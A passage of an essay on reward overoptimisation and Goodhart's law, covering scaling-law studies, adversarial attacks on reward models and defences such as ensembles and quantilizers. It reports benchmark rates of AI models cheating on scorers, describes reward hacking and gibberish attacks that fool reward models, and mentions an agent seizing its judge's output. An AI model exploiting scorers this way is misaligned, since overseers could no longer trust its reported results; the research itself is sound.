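An agent that knows how to exploit a scorer may not do it. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports that on the Center for AI Safety's CheatBench, the chance of cheating was 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for the next most honest model and 78% for Grok. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives figures from the security company Gray Swan that range from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 4.1%. The two rates for Claude Opus 5.5 differ by a factor of nearly three, so the exact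 rates mean little outside each test. But all these models can presumably work out how a simple test is scored, and they differ enormously in how often they exploit that knowledge. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, says that telling a model to do its own work sometimes helps. The model knows just as much about the scorer after that instruction, so the improvement gives some support to Turner's claim that an agent's motives matter as well as its ability to find loopholes.

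## Whether more search finds errors or real successes

In the classic attack on a classifier, every gain in the wrong class's score is error, but a planner can usually also raise its score by succeeding. If its goal is to cure a disease, it can find a drug that works or one that only looks as if it works. Which of the two a hard search finds depends on the upper tails, meaning how quickly very good options become rare compared with large overestimates.

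### The best of 10,000 options

Suppose each option's score is its true value V plus an error X. V and X are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A planner scores 10,000 options and picks the one with the highest score.

The largest of 10,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.85. Each option's score is the sum of its true value and an independent error, both with a standard deviation of 1. The scores therefore have a standard deviation of √2, and the highest averages about 3.85 × √2, or 5.4. Value and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average each makes up half of the highest score, or about 2.7. The planner overrates its choice by that amount, but the choice is still better than all but about 1 in 300 of the options.

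Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the general rule for normal curves. When both averages are zero,

expected true value = score × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)),

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If the error's variance is 3 instead of 1, the true value's share falls from a half to a quarter. Under this rule a higher score always means a higher expected value, so more search always helps.

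The gap between 5.4 and 2.7 is the same overestimate as in Goodhart's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006) had already described it in *The Optimizer's Curse* as the disappointment that decision analysts can expect when they recommend the alternative with the highest estimate. In a 2007 correction, they replaced some of their simulated figures but kept the finding that disappointment is smaller when the alternatives' true values are further apart.

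They recommend adjusting each estimate towards what the analyst would have expected beforehand, which in the example above means halving every score. This removes the disappointment, but the same option still comes first. In this form, the optimizer's curse makes a planner too optimistic without making its search harmful. Turner accepts that it affects his own choices between research directions.

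### When the errors have a heavy tail

The tails of a normal distribution thin out very fast. Of the draws that exceed 4 standard deviations, fewer than 1 in 100 also exceed 5. A very high score from error alone or value alone is therefore extremely rare, and the top-scoring candidate usually has a good deal of both.

Now suppose the error follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with much heavier tails than the normal distribution. The chance that the error exceeds a large number x is about 1.1/x³, and more than half of the errors above 4 are also above 5. The table gives the winner's average true value with V still standard normal.

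| Options compared | Normal error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.44 | 0.03 |

When errors are heavy-tailed, a little search helps, but a lot of search is nearly useless. The highest-scoring of 10,000 options scores about 30 on average, and almost all of that is error. These errors also have a larger variance than before, 3 instead of 1, but that explains little of the loss, because with normal errors of variance 3 the highest-scoring option would still have a true value of 1.9 on average.

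An adjustment like Smith and Winkler's would now change which option the planner chooses. An option that scores 3 has an expected true value of about 1.0, while one that scores 25 has an expected true value of only about 0.16. A planner that knew this would pass over its highest-scoring options. But it would have to know how its scorer's errors are distributed, and it would learn little about the extreme errors from ordinary tests.

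Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this decline is general. They model search as accepting a random option whose score is at least t, and then raising t. They assume that

- V and X are independent, and V has a finite average;
- X is subexponential, which roughly means that when two errors add up to something huge, one of them is almost always responsible for nearly all of it;
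- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X, so that for some p above 1, t^p × P(V > t) becomes negligible compared with P(X > t).

Then, as t grows,

the average of V among options with V + X ≥ t approaches the average of V among all options.

The search does no better than choosing at random. Conversely, if the error X has a tail light enough that P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) falls to zero as t grows, and true value has no upper limit, then the true value of the accepted options provably grows without limit.

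That last condition matters for edge instantiation because many goals have an upper limit. No plan can do better than a completely full cauldron and a dry floor. Once a planner has found a plan that achieves this, any further rise in its score is error, as it is for someone attacking a classifier inside the ball. Unlike the attacker, a planner can also raise its score by finding plans that are actually better, but if people can fully achieve the goal, those improvements eventually run out.

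Developers often try to keep a language model away from a reward model's errors by penalising KL divergence. This measures how far training has shifted the probabilities of the model's answers:

KL = sum over answers of P(answer) × log [P(answer) / Q(answer)],

where Q is the model before training and P the model after it. Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty can fail when errors have heavy tails. With the Student's t errors above, a model could give a total probability of 1 in 100,000 to answers whose error exceeds a million. That would raise its average reward by at least 10, for a KL of about 0.0003. Simply taking the better of two answers costs 0.19. So a model can look almost unchanged by this measure and earn an enormous reward while its answers are hardly any better on average. Training need not find that particular solution, as they acknowledge.

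### Errors that depend on the true value

The weakest assumption in this account is that error is independent of value. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an earlier essay by two of the same researchers, concedes that ambitious plans probably vary more in value and are also harder to evaluate. A reviewer of the essay objected more strongly that extremal failures don't behave like independent noise at all. For example, smiles on human-looking faces are a sign of happy people today, but they wouldn't be in a world with far more imitation faces than people.

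Kwa and colleagues give an example in which a search fails because error depends on true value, even though no error has a heavy tail. True value is standard normal. Options with a true value between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other options have no error. The scorer is right on average at every level of true value. To score 6, an option needs either a true value of 6, which happens about once in a billion draws, or a true value between −1 and 1 and an error of 5 to 7, which is 2.5 to 3.5 standard deviations. The second is far more likely, so almost all options with very high scores have middling true values, and the expected true value falls back to zero.

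True value can fall even further when the worst options have the largest errors. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) describes such a case, in which true value is never below 0 and averages 1. For one setting of the paper's formula, options that score above a large number m have an average true value of about 1/m², so those above 10 are worth about a hundredth of the average. An unlimited search in this case selects nearly the worst options available, whereas with independent errors it does no worse than chance. This is closer to what people fear from edge instantiation, since a universe of tiny smiling faces would be far worse than a random outcome.

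Dependence can arise quite simply. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, consider questions with right and wrong answers. A system generates n answers and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. Suppose the scores of right answers follow a normal curve with average μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers follow one with μ_w and σ_w. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy first rises with n and then falls towards zero. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

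n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

Suppose the averages differ by 1 and the right answers have a standard deviation of 1. If the wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, n* is about 7. If theirs is 1.25, n* is about 3,000. A developer might easily overlook this difference in spread, but it determines whether sampling becomes unsafe after a handful of samples or only after thousands.

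The same analysis explains why a standard test of a reward model can be misleading about accuracy at large n. The test measures how often a right answer outscores a wrong one, and going from one sample to two improves accuracy exactly when this happens more than half the time. Accuracy at large n depends on the extreme scores, and the test includes very few of those.

The model is limited by its use of just two groups of answers and normal curves, but the rise and fall is a common pattern. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for several ways of selecting answers, true reward has at most one turning point as the search gets stronger. True reward may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

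### Where true reward peaks

Gao and colleagues set out to measure the turning point. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They had the gold model compare 100,000 pairs of answers and used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then searched for answers that a small model scored highly and checked how the gold model scored them.

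They searched both by selecting the best of n answers, known as best-of-n sampling, and by reinforcement learning. They measured the amount of search by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model. For best-of-n sampling,

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

which is about 5.9 for 1,000 samples and 10 for 60,000. With R for the gain in gold score, the curves that fitted best were

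best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

Here α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly overoptimisation pulls it down. Both values depend on the reward model and the method. Gao and colleagues chose these forms because they fitted the data, not because a theory implied them. However, they chose the best-of-n curve using at most 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

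The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n sampling and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. For example, with the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 samples, with a gain of 1.25. The gain falls to zero only at d = 5, which would take about 200 billion samples. If β is 0.15 instead, the peak moves to about 180,000 samples and the gain there rises to 1.67.

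Larger reward models had a smaller β with both methods, so they withstood more search and led to better answers. More training data also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. Making the language model larger had little effect on the KL at which the gold score peaked. A model with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL as one with 1.2 billion, although it gained less from the search because it started out better.

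This is mildly reassuring about more capable systems, but Gao and colleagues warn against extrapolating from it. Their language models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and the curves may not hold for models that can. They attribute the fall mostly to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law.

The fall that Gao and colleagues measured is also evidence about the kind of error reward models make. Kwa and colleagues looked at the scores that one reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to 16,000 texts by a chat model. The scores roughly followed a normal curve. If the reward model's errors are also light-tailed, and independent of quality, more search should keep improving the answers. Kwa and colleagues think the fall happened because the errors are not independent of quality, since answers that the reward model badly overrates also tend to have features people dislike. They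 say a stronger search might still find a heavy tail.

An example from Gao and colleagues shows that the gold model, itself a learned scorer, also makes errors. For the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado and had a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge. These curves therefore measure how far one reward model departs from another. Gao and colleagues say they leave out the further gap between the labels and what people actually want.

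### Later measurements

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, with no separate reward model. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers. Overoptimisation therefore does not require an explicit scorer.

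Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the best-of-n experiment with newer and larger models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the reward models they trained had 0.6 to 4 billion. They measured how the peak depends on the number of comparisons M in the training data, a relationship that Gao and colleagues had not been able to determine. As M rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak grew roughly as √(log M). If the peak were exactly proportional to √(log M), 500 times as much data would raise it by only 40%. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted almost as well, so the precise formula is uncertain, but the peak grows very slowly under either one. The pattern also held when they added noise that reversed about a third of the labels.

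Their theory treats the search as a choice among options with independent, normally distributed values, based on M comparisons. If K is the limit on KL divergence, σ the standard deviation of true value and p the share of options relevant to a given question, the gain can't exceed

σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM)).

Searching beyond a KL of about log(pM) therefore brings no reliable benefit, because the comparisons contain no information about which of the remaining options are better. This explains why real gains stop even for a goal with no upper limit, but it doesn't by itself explain why true reward sometimes falls afterwards.

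Gao and colleagues had also suspected that reward models that do equally well on ordinary test data would be equally robust to search, and found weak evidence for this. An experiment with a newer kind of reward model counts against it. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge which of two stories is better, then used these judges to train other models to write. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on a fixed set of stories than judges that answered at once. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the writing models trained with judges that answered at once reached a higher peak quality, according to a larger gold judge.

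In one run with a reasoning judge, the writer's gold rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501. By then, a writer trained with an untrained version of the same judge had a rating of 542. Partly trained reasoning judges could also produce better writers than fully trained judges, even though the fully trained judges were more accurate. Larger judges generally helped, as in 2022.

Raychev and colleagues trained the two kinds of judge by different methods, so these results don't show that reasoning makes a judge easier to exploit. The gold judge agreed with Reddit votes on about 79% of human-written story pairs, but it may have been less reliable on the stories the writers produced later. A limited check with another judge was inconclusive. Still, the experiment supports the prediction from Yano and colleagues' model that accuracy on ordinary pairs is a poor guide to what happens under a hard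 search.

### What kind of error the search finds

Overoptimisation curves fit the single-phenomenon view, since a search against a reward model goes well at first, then finds inputs that the model overrates. But the curves record only scores, so they don't show which of two very different flaws caused the overrating. The reward model might respond to odd combinations of words that mean nothing to a reader, much as a classifier responds to a faint pattern. Or it might have an ordinary bias, such as a preference for long answers.

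Gao and colleagues use answer length to explain how the fall could happen. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and a search will then make answers longer than is useful. They had seen needlessly long answers in other experiments. Length is probably not the whole explanation, though. In the 2024 work on direct training, weaker models relied more on length, but correcting for length did not stop overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

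Best-of-n sampling is unlikely to find the most exotic errors, because it can only choose among answers that the language model writes. Kwa and colleagues also ran a gradient-guided attack on Starling, of the kind used to find jailbreaks. The chat model would have produced the resulting string of tokens about once in 10^582 attempts. Making that string 1% of the model's output would require a KL divergence of about 13, as much as taking the best of 1.7 million answers, and would raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

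So the fall in the best-of-n curves must come mostly from errors that turn up in fairly normal text. These errors are more like a bias that a careful reader could notice than like the classic adversarial example, which random sampling almost never produces. We can say less about reinforcement learning, because it changes the language model during training and so can make strange answers common.

Researchers could test which explanation is right by rewording answers from beyond the peak without changing their meaning or length. If the reward model's scores dropped, it would have been responding to fragile details of wording. Crawford and colleagues found a similar effect in images, where small crops and rotations undid the adversarial examples that exploited quirks of a single network. If the scores stayed high, the reward model would be overrating something about the content, and the failure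 would be more like the cauldron in the flooded room.

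## Which defences carry over from one to the other

Whether a reward model overrates odd wording or has an ordinary bias, developers can correct the model or restrain the search for outputs it scores highly. A planner's designers can likewise correct its scorer or restrain its search. The owner of an image classifier can only correct the classifier, because the attacker controls the search.

### Training on attacks

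*Ironing Out the Squiggles* explains the standard form of adversarial training, which comes from Aleksander Madry and colleagues. For a picture x with label y, an attack program looks for the change δ, of size at most ε, that makes the network's loss (its measure of error) as large as possible. It takes a step along the gradient, moves the picture back to the nearest permitted one if the change has become too large, and repeats. Engineers then adjust the network's weights to

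minimise the average, over the training pictures, of the largest loss on x + δ with label y.

On handwritten digits, a network trained this way resisted the attack until the changes reached a Euclidean size of about 4. At that size, the attack erased part of the loop of a 9 to make a 7 or a 4, so people would have read the digit differently too. The network remained vulnerable to some attacks that don't use the gradient.

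The formula gives x + δ the same label as x. This requires that someone has already labelled x and that, if x shows a dog, every image within distance ε of it also shows a dog.

Neither assumption transfers easily to plans. A plan for filling a cauldron and the same plan with a tap left running are almost identical, but the second floods the room. The plans a hard search finds may also be far from any that people have rated, as the reader who commented on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* objected. The reader added that having people rate each situation would be slow and expensive, because current systems need so many examples, and that people's judgement may also have adversarial examples.

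Training a network for 100 rounds on 50,000 pictures, with a fresh attack on each picture in every round, requires 5 million labels. The program copies these labels from the original pictures. If a person had to judge each attack instead, at one minute per attack, the work would take about 40 years of full-time labour.

Progress on defending image classifiers has been slow, even though the correct label for an attacked picture is already known. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini estimates that researchers wrote more than 9,000 papers on the problem in ten years. In 2020, the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 seemed to be rising steadily, but it levelled off over the next four years. He thinks alignment is harder because nobody can write down its objective as precisely as "give the picture its original label". Text might be easier to defend than pictures because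 there are far fewer possible inputs. But he says he can test a defence for image classifiers in two days, and he knows of nobody who can do the same for a language model.

### Reward models retrained on their own mistakes

Developers can get around the shortage of labels if they have a reliable sign that an attack has found something bad. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used disagreement between two reward models as that sign. They trained a language model to write answers that the target reward model scored highly and a second one scored very low. They then paired each successful attack with an ordinary answer to the same question, automatically labelled the ordinary answer as better, and retrained the target with these pairs included.

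To check the attacks, four annotators compared 50 pairs of answers for each method. An attack succeeded if they preferred the answer that the reward model had scored lower. The table also includes two simpler attacks, one that replaces words with synonyms and one that trains a model on the reward for three times the optimal time.

| Reward model attacked | Synonyms | Ordinary overoptimisation | Trained attacker |
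|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 13% | 24% | 83% |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 18% | 18% | 79% |

The trained attacker found a different weakness in each model. One gave high scores to answers that just repeated the question, another to long answers with nonsense in the middle, and another to answers without punctuation. Replacing words with synonyms, the closest equivalent of a small perturbation, missed most of these errors. So a reward model that resists small changes to ordinary answers may still be easy to exploit.

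Ordinary overoptimisation was also much worse than the trained attacker at finding bad answers. Bukharin and colleagues observed in a synthetic test that overoptimised models often wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. Searching for disagreement between scorers therefore finds more bad answers than only maximising a score, at least over this length of training.

Bukharin and colleagues retrained their reward models with about 1,000 added pairs and repeated the process once, after which their attack no longer succeeded. Language models trained with the new reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as before. In the synthetic test, their best quality rose only slightly, so the main benefit was longer training before the reward stopped tracking quality. The procedure took 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. Adding many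 more pairs made the results worse, probably because the attacks were too similar to one another.

This is evidence that adversarial training can carry over from inputs near the data to a search with far more freedom. But a defence that stops one attack may not stop others. New opponents still beat the retrained Go programs in most games. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, searched beyond natural language and found that leading reward models scored some gibberish above good answers by GPT-5. Random gibberish scored very low, so the high scores depended on the search. Bukharin and colleagues' attacker would have missed most such text because it had to write the way a language model normally writes. Zhang and colleagues suggest training on the gibberish too, but leave that to future work.

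The automatic labels also limit what a model can learn from the method. The method labels an answer as bad when two scorers give it very different scores. For a planner, the same rule would mark down strange plans in general, including excellent ones. It would miss the flood if both scorers rated it highly.

### Distrusting whatever the search finds

*Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) builds this caution about strange options into the scorer's training. The method is for an engineer who has measured values for past designs, such as proteins or robot bodies, and wants a better design but can't run new experiments during the search. It has four steps.

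1. Start training a network to predict a design's value from the records.
2. From recorded designs, follow the network's gradient uphill for 50 steps, to reach designs that the network may overrate.
3. Adjust the network's weights to minimise

   ½ × (average squared error on the records) + α × (average prediction for the reached designs − average prediction for the recorded designs),

   then return to step 2 and repeat until training ends.
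4. Starting from the best recorded designs, follow the finished network's gradient for 50 steps and propose the results.

Suppose the network predicts an average of 2 for the recorded designs and 9 for the reached ones, and α is 0.5. The extra term is then 0.5 × (9 − 2) = 3.5. Training can reduce this term by lowering the predictions for the reached designs. Lowering every prediction by the same amount wouldn't change the term, because the difference would stay at 7.

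The method needs no labels for the reached designs and does not assume that nearby designs are equally good. Trabucco and colleagues point out that the usual remedy for adversarial examples, which makes the model's output change smoothly, may fail when the true value changes abruptly. Their own proof still assumes some smoothness in the true value. It shows that if α is large enough, the network's predictions for the reached designs are on average no higher than the designs' true values. The result does not guarantee this for each design, and it covers only designs within about as many steps as the training used, which is why step 4 stops at 50.

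The tests of the method covered seven design tasks, and each method compared proposed 128 designs per task. The table gives the best and median scores among each set of 128, normalised and averaged over the tasks.

| Method | Best of 128 designs | Median design |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 0.750 | 0.464 |
| Several networks, lowest prediction | 0.829 | 0.529 |
| Several networks, average prediction | 0.852 | 0.528 |
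| Conservative network | 0.985 | 0.590 |

The conservative network came within one standard deviation of the best result on four of the seven tasks. One earlier method also did so on four tasks, but its average was much lower. Taking more steps uphill soon made the designs worse with an ordinary network, while their quality stayed fairly stable with the conservative one.

The median score matters more for a planner than the best of 128 proposals, because a planner usually carries out one plan and can't take it back. In one task, each design was a set of 5,126 weights for controlling a hopping robot. The median proposal scored 0.375 and the best design in the records scored 1.0, so an engineer would have done better to reuse the old design than to pick a new one at random.

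This method could help with the flooded room in the version where a network learns from pictures of cauldrons in dry rooms. A search that starts from those pictures and raises the network's rating would probably add water. Training would then lower the rating of overfull cauldrons, even though nobody had labelled a flood. The method would not affect a hand-written count of buckets, which has no weights to adjust.

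The method should work much like adversarial training against an attacker who alters a picture of a dog to get it classified as an ostrich, since it lowers the "ostrich" score on altered pictures. It could make things worse when the attacker wants a low score. A scorer that gives lower scores to unfamiliar inputs is more easily made to miss a real stop sign or spam email, because the attacker only has to make the input look unfamiliar.

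### Guarantees within a fixed radius

Some defences for classifiers come with a proof that no change up to a certain size can alter the label. A linear scorer shows how such a proof works. If every input may move by at most ε, the score can change by at most

ε × (the sum of the sizes of the weights).

With 10,000 weights of size 0.01, the sum is 100. If "dog" leads "cat" by 0.5 on some picture, no change of less than 0.005 per pixel can reverse the verdict, whatever method the attacker uses. This is stronger than the result of any test, because it covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. (The label may still be wrong if ε is so large that a permitted change alters what people see.)

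The proof covers only a ball around one picture, and most of a planner's options lie outside every such ball. Gaziv and colleagues trained classifiers against changes of up to 10, less than a tenth of the usual distance of 130 between two photographs. Because these pictures have 150,528 dimensions, a ball of radius 10 fills only about one part in 10^167,000 of a ball of radius 130, and a million such balls would hardly change the figure. Comparing volumes exaggerates the problem, because most of the larger ball is noise that a planner may never produce. But a planner that moves the furniture can easily change a photograph of the room by 130.

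Limiting the scorer's slope everywhere, instead of only near a few pictures, would also constrain the score far from those pictures. If the score can rise by at most 0.05 per unit of distance, a change of size 1 may raise it too little to matter. At a distance of 130, though, the score can rise by up to 6.5, which could easily be enough to put a terrible outcome ahead of a good one. A limit tight enough to be useful at that distance would leave the scorer almost unable to tell a dog from a cat.

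A proof of this kind could protect a planner from tiny disturbances in what its camera sees, but not from its own choice of a distant outcome. The proof about conservative objective models is more useful to a planner because it covers designs the search reaches, although its guarantee is weaker.

### Several scorers at once

Developers can also train several scorers, called an ensemble, and combine their ratings by taking the average, the lowest, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. All three methods help if the scorers make different mistakes.

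Suppose each scorer's error has variance 1 and any two scorers' errors have correlation c. The error in the average of k scorers then has variance

c + (1 − c)/k.

If the errors are independent, c is 0 and developers can make the error as small as they like by adding scorers. If c is 0.5, the variance can't fall below 0.5 however many scorers they train. With one scorer, the planner that chose the best of 10,000 options got an average true value of 2.7, when true values and errors were both normally distributed. Five scorers with independent errors raise this to 3.5. With a correlation of 0.5, five scorers raise it to 3.0, and an unlimited number would raise it only to 3.1.

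Image classifiers share many of their errors, and may even give the same adversarial example the same wrong class. Averaging over several networks should remove many of the single-network quirks that Crawford and colleagues found the smallest attacks rely on, but it would offer little protection at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255.

Reward models show much the same pattern. Bukharin and colleagues report that in earlier work, ensembles could "slow (but not prevent)" reward hacking. In their own synthetic test, disagreement between two reward models had almost no correlation with quality for ordinary answers (−0.05), but a strong negative one for the trained attacker's answers (−0.70). Disagreement is therefore good at exposing extreme answers, but penalising it adds noise when comparing ordinary ones.

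Bukharin and colleagues found that attacks on one of their three large reward models rarely succeeded against another. This doesn't show that shared errors are uncommon, because the attacker looked for answers on which two models disagreed and so avoided the errors they shared. The researchers accept that their method may miss an answer that every model overrates. The near-empty answers that Zhao and colleagues collected are an example, since they fooled judges from several companies.

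Ensembles also had a limited benefit in the design tasks. When Trabucco and colleagues designed the body of a four-legged robot, the best design from a single network scored 0.293. An ensemble raised this to between 0.445 and 0.479, still below the 0.565 scored by the best design already in the records.

Ensembles are probably least useful against the classic cases of edge instantiation. If all the training pictures show dry rooms, every scorer trained on them lacks the same information about floods. If five hand-written goals all leave out the floor, flooding it won't make their scores disagree. An ensemble helps when at least one scorer responds to what the others miss.

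### Concepts that stay close to their examples

Conservative concepts came from work on edge instantiation, not from computer vision. Arbital defines the problem as finding a category that is simple but includes as little as possible. Suppose a teacher says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and that 4, 14 and 28 do not. "All odd numbers" fits and is simple, but it includes −1 and 9^999. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" is more conservative, and "prime numbers from 3 to 19" is more conservative still. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" includes the least, but it is a list rather than a simple rule and gives the system nothing new to make.

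A system that learned smiles conservatively might accept only the smiles of humans who feel pleasure. That rules out molecular faces but might not rule out giving people heroin, so Arbital presents the idea as one safeguard among several. The same principle can apply to plans. A conservative planner would make a burrito by buying ingredients and cooking them, because people usually make burritos that way. If the best plan had an unusual step, such as building a nanomachine, the planner could show that step to a person before going ahead.

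One commenter summarised conservatism as an extra penalty for false positives, such as counting each one as heavily as 100 false negatives. Yudkowsky had resisted a similar summary because the training examples may be ambiguous in ways nobody has noticed. For example, if none of the burritos in the training examples contains poison, a heavier penalty changes nothing. A conservative learner has to reject poisoned burritos because they differ from the good examples, even though it has never seen one labelled as bad.

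Another commenter suggested that adversarially trained classifiers may already draw more conservative boundaries. Salvatore and colleagues' measurements partly support this. The most robust classifiers confidently accepted a much narrower range of pictures than ordinary ones did, though still a far wider range than people would. But a conservative learner would also need a tight boundary around each example, whereas adversarial training tends to loosen it.

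An image classifier with a conservative concept of "ostrich" should reject an altered image of a dog, since the image looks little like the ostriches in its training data. But it would also reject real ostriches in unusual poses, and an equally conservative stop sign classifier might miss a sign with a few stickers on it. False negatives do much less harm in planning than in classification, because a cook needs only one safe burrito, while a self-driving car needs to recognise every stop sign. Conservative concepts are therefore better suited to planners.

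Christiano (2016) doubted that designers need to work on conservative concepts directly. He felt hopeless about the project if it relied on the system happening to generalise "burrito" as designers intended. But if they have a judge that can tell whether something is a burrito, a learner that optimises for the judge's approval will learn on its own which burritos are certain to pass. The judge can also be more powerful than the learner. If designers run it on 1% of the burritos, it can use 50 times as many resources per burrito as the learner and still use only half as many in total.

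Yudkowsky asked whether the cook might seize control of the judge's output, or use poisons that the judge's builders had never heard of. Christiano agreed that the judge would be very hard to build if it had to be extremely powerful, but thought it probably needed to be only modestly more powerful than the cook. This seems to move the difficulty from the concept to the judge, because a judge that learns from examples needs its own concept, and the cook will then look for whatever satisfies that concept.

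Arbital also warns that a conservative category may still contain a few dangerous members, and that a system searching it for the highest score may pick one of them.

### Quantilizers

A quantilizer avoids this problem by not taking the highest-scoring option. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it for goals that leave out something people care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent that maximises its stock market winnings regardless of whether it causes a crash.

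The designers first need a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action under some safe way of behaving, such as imitating people. The quantilizer ranks those actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative frequencies. With q = 0.1, it picks from the best tenth. An action in that tenth becomes ten times as likely as before, and every other action becomes impossible, apart from some adjustment for ties. In general,

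probability under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × probability under the base distribution.

If costs are never negative, a quantilizer can raise the expected cost by at most a factor of 1/q. Suppose people filling cauldrons cause an average of $5 of damage that the goal doesn't account for. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 causes at most $50 on average, even if all its scores are wrong. If one ordinary attempt in a million ends in a flood, at most one in 100,000 of the quantilizer's attempts does, whereas a maximiser that scores floods highest causes one every time.

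The bound is only useful if ordinary behaviour is safe enough. If a tenth of ordinary attempts end in a flood and those attempts score highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 floods the room every time. The bound also applies only to a single choice. A quantilizer that selects ten successive actions separately, each with q = 0.1, could make a disastrous sequence 10^10 times as likely as it is under ordinary behaviour. Designers can avoid this by having the quantilizer choose a whole policy at once.

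Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's guarantee in terms of the total result. Let k be the most that ordinary behaviour loses on average through effects the score leaves out. If those effects are never good, the expected result is at least

(average score of the top fraction q) − k/q.

Suppose that scores follow a normal curve with an average of 12 and a standard deviation of 10, and that k is 1.

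| q | Average score | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 12.0 | 11.0 |
| 0.2 | 26.0 | 21.0 |
| 0.1 | 29.5 | 19.5 |
| 0.01 | 38.7 | −61.3 |

Selection improves the guarantee up to a point, but too much destroys it. Best-of-n sampling has a similar bound, with n in place of 1/q, because an answer can be chosen only if it is one of the n the system generates. Gao and colleagues' reward curves, which rise and then fall as n grows, are consistent with this, though the bound doesn't predict where they peak.

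The guarantee depends on which effects the score leaves out. If those effects can be enormously good as well as enormously bad, a few very beneficial ordinary actions can offset very harmful ones in the average, and only exact imitation keeps a guarantee. If the harm has a known limit, either imitation or plain maximisation gives the best guarantee. *When to use quantilization* argues that limits on benefits or harms are unrealistic in general, because an AI system's actions could have astronomical effects. For a fully general task, even the demonstrated actions might affect the whole future. Imitation would still be safe in theory, but would mostly produce systems that think faster than people but no better. The essay leaves open whether Taylor's assumption suits some narrower tasks, for which doing slightly better than a person is enough.

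Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated games with a flawed score. In one, a car earned points for moving right but had to reach a finishing line elsewhere. In another, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, and in the third, a pinball player could keep earning points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Carey trained networks to imitate the best-scoring fraction of human demonstrations and compared these networks with a reinforcement learning agent and with plain imitation.

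The quantilizers beat the reinforcement learning agent in all three games. They clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopping robot, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse in the other two games. Pinball was the only game in which the guarantee applied, so the theory was a poor guide to where quantilizers would do best. The networks only approximated a true quantilizer, because they learned from a limited number of demonstrations. The results are decent evidence that less optimisation avoids bad extremes, but only weak evidence that quantilizers improve on imitation.

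A quantilizer doesn't stop an image attacker, because it leaves the classifier's errors in place and relies on the searcher not to look for them. If an attacker chose at random from the best tenth of random noise patterns, the classifier would usually be safe, because harmful patterns are extremely rare and each would be at most ten times as likely as if the attacker had chosen from all the patterns at random. But an attacker has no reason to limit the search this way. Agents that don't optimise an evaluation are also a defence only for someone who designs the searcher. Carlini advises alignment researchers to choose problems that don't require them to solve adversarial examples first, and restraining the search is one way to follow that advice.

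### The defences compared

| Defence | Against small perturbations | Against a planner | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Helps within the changes it covers | Helps if developers can label what the search finds | Bukharin and colleagues: reward training keeps improving for 2–3 times as long; new attacks may still work |
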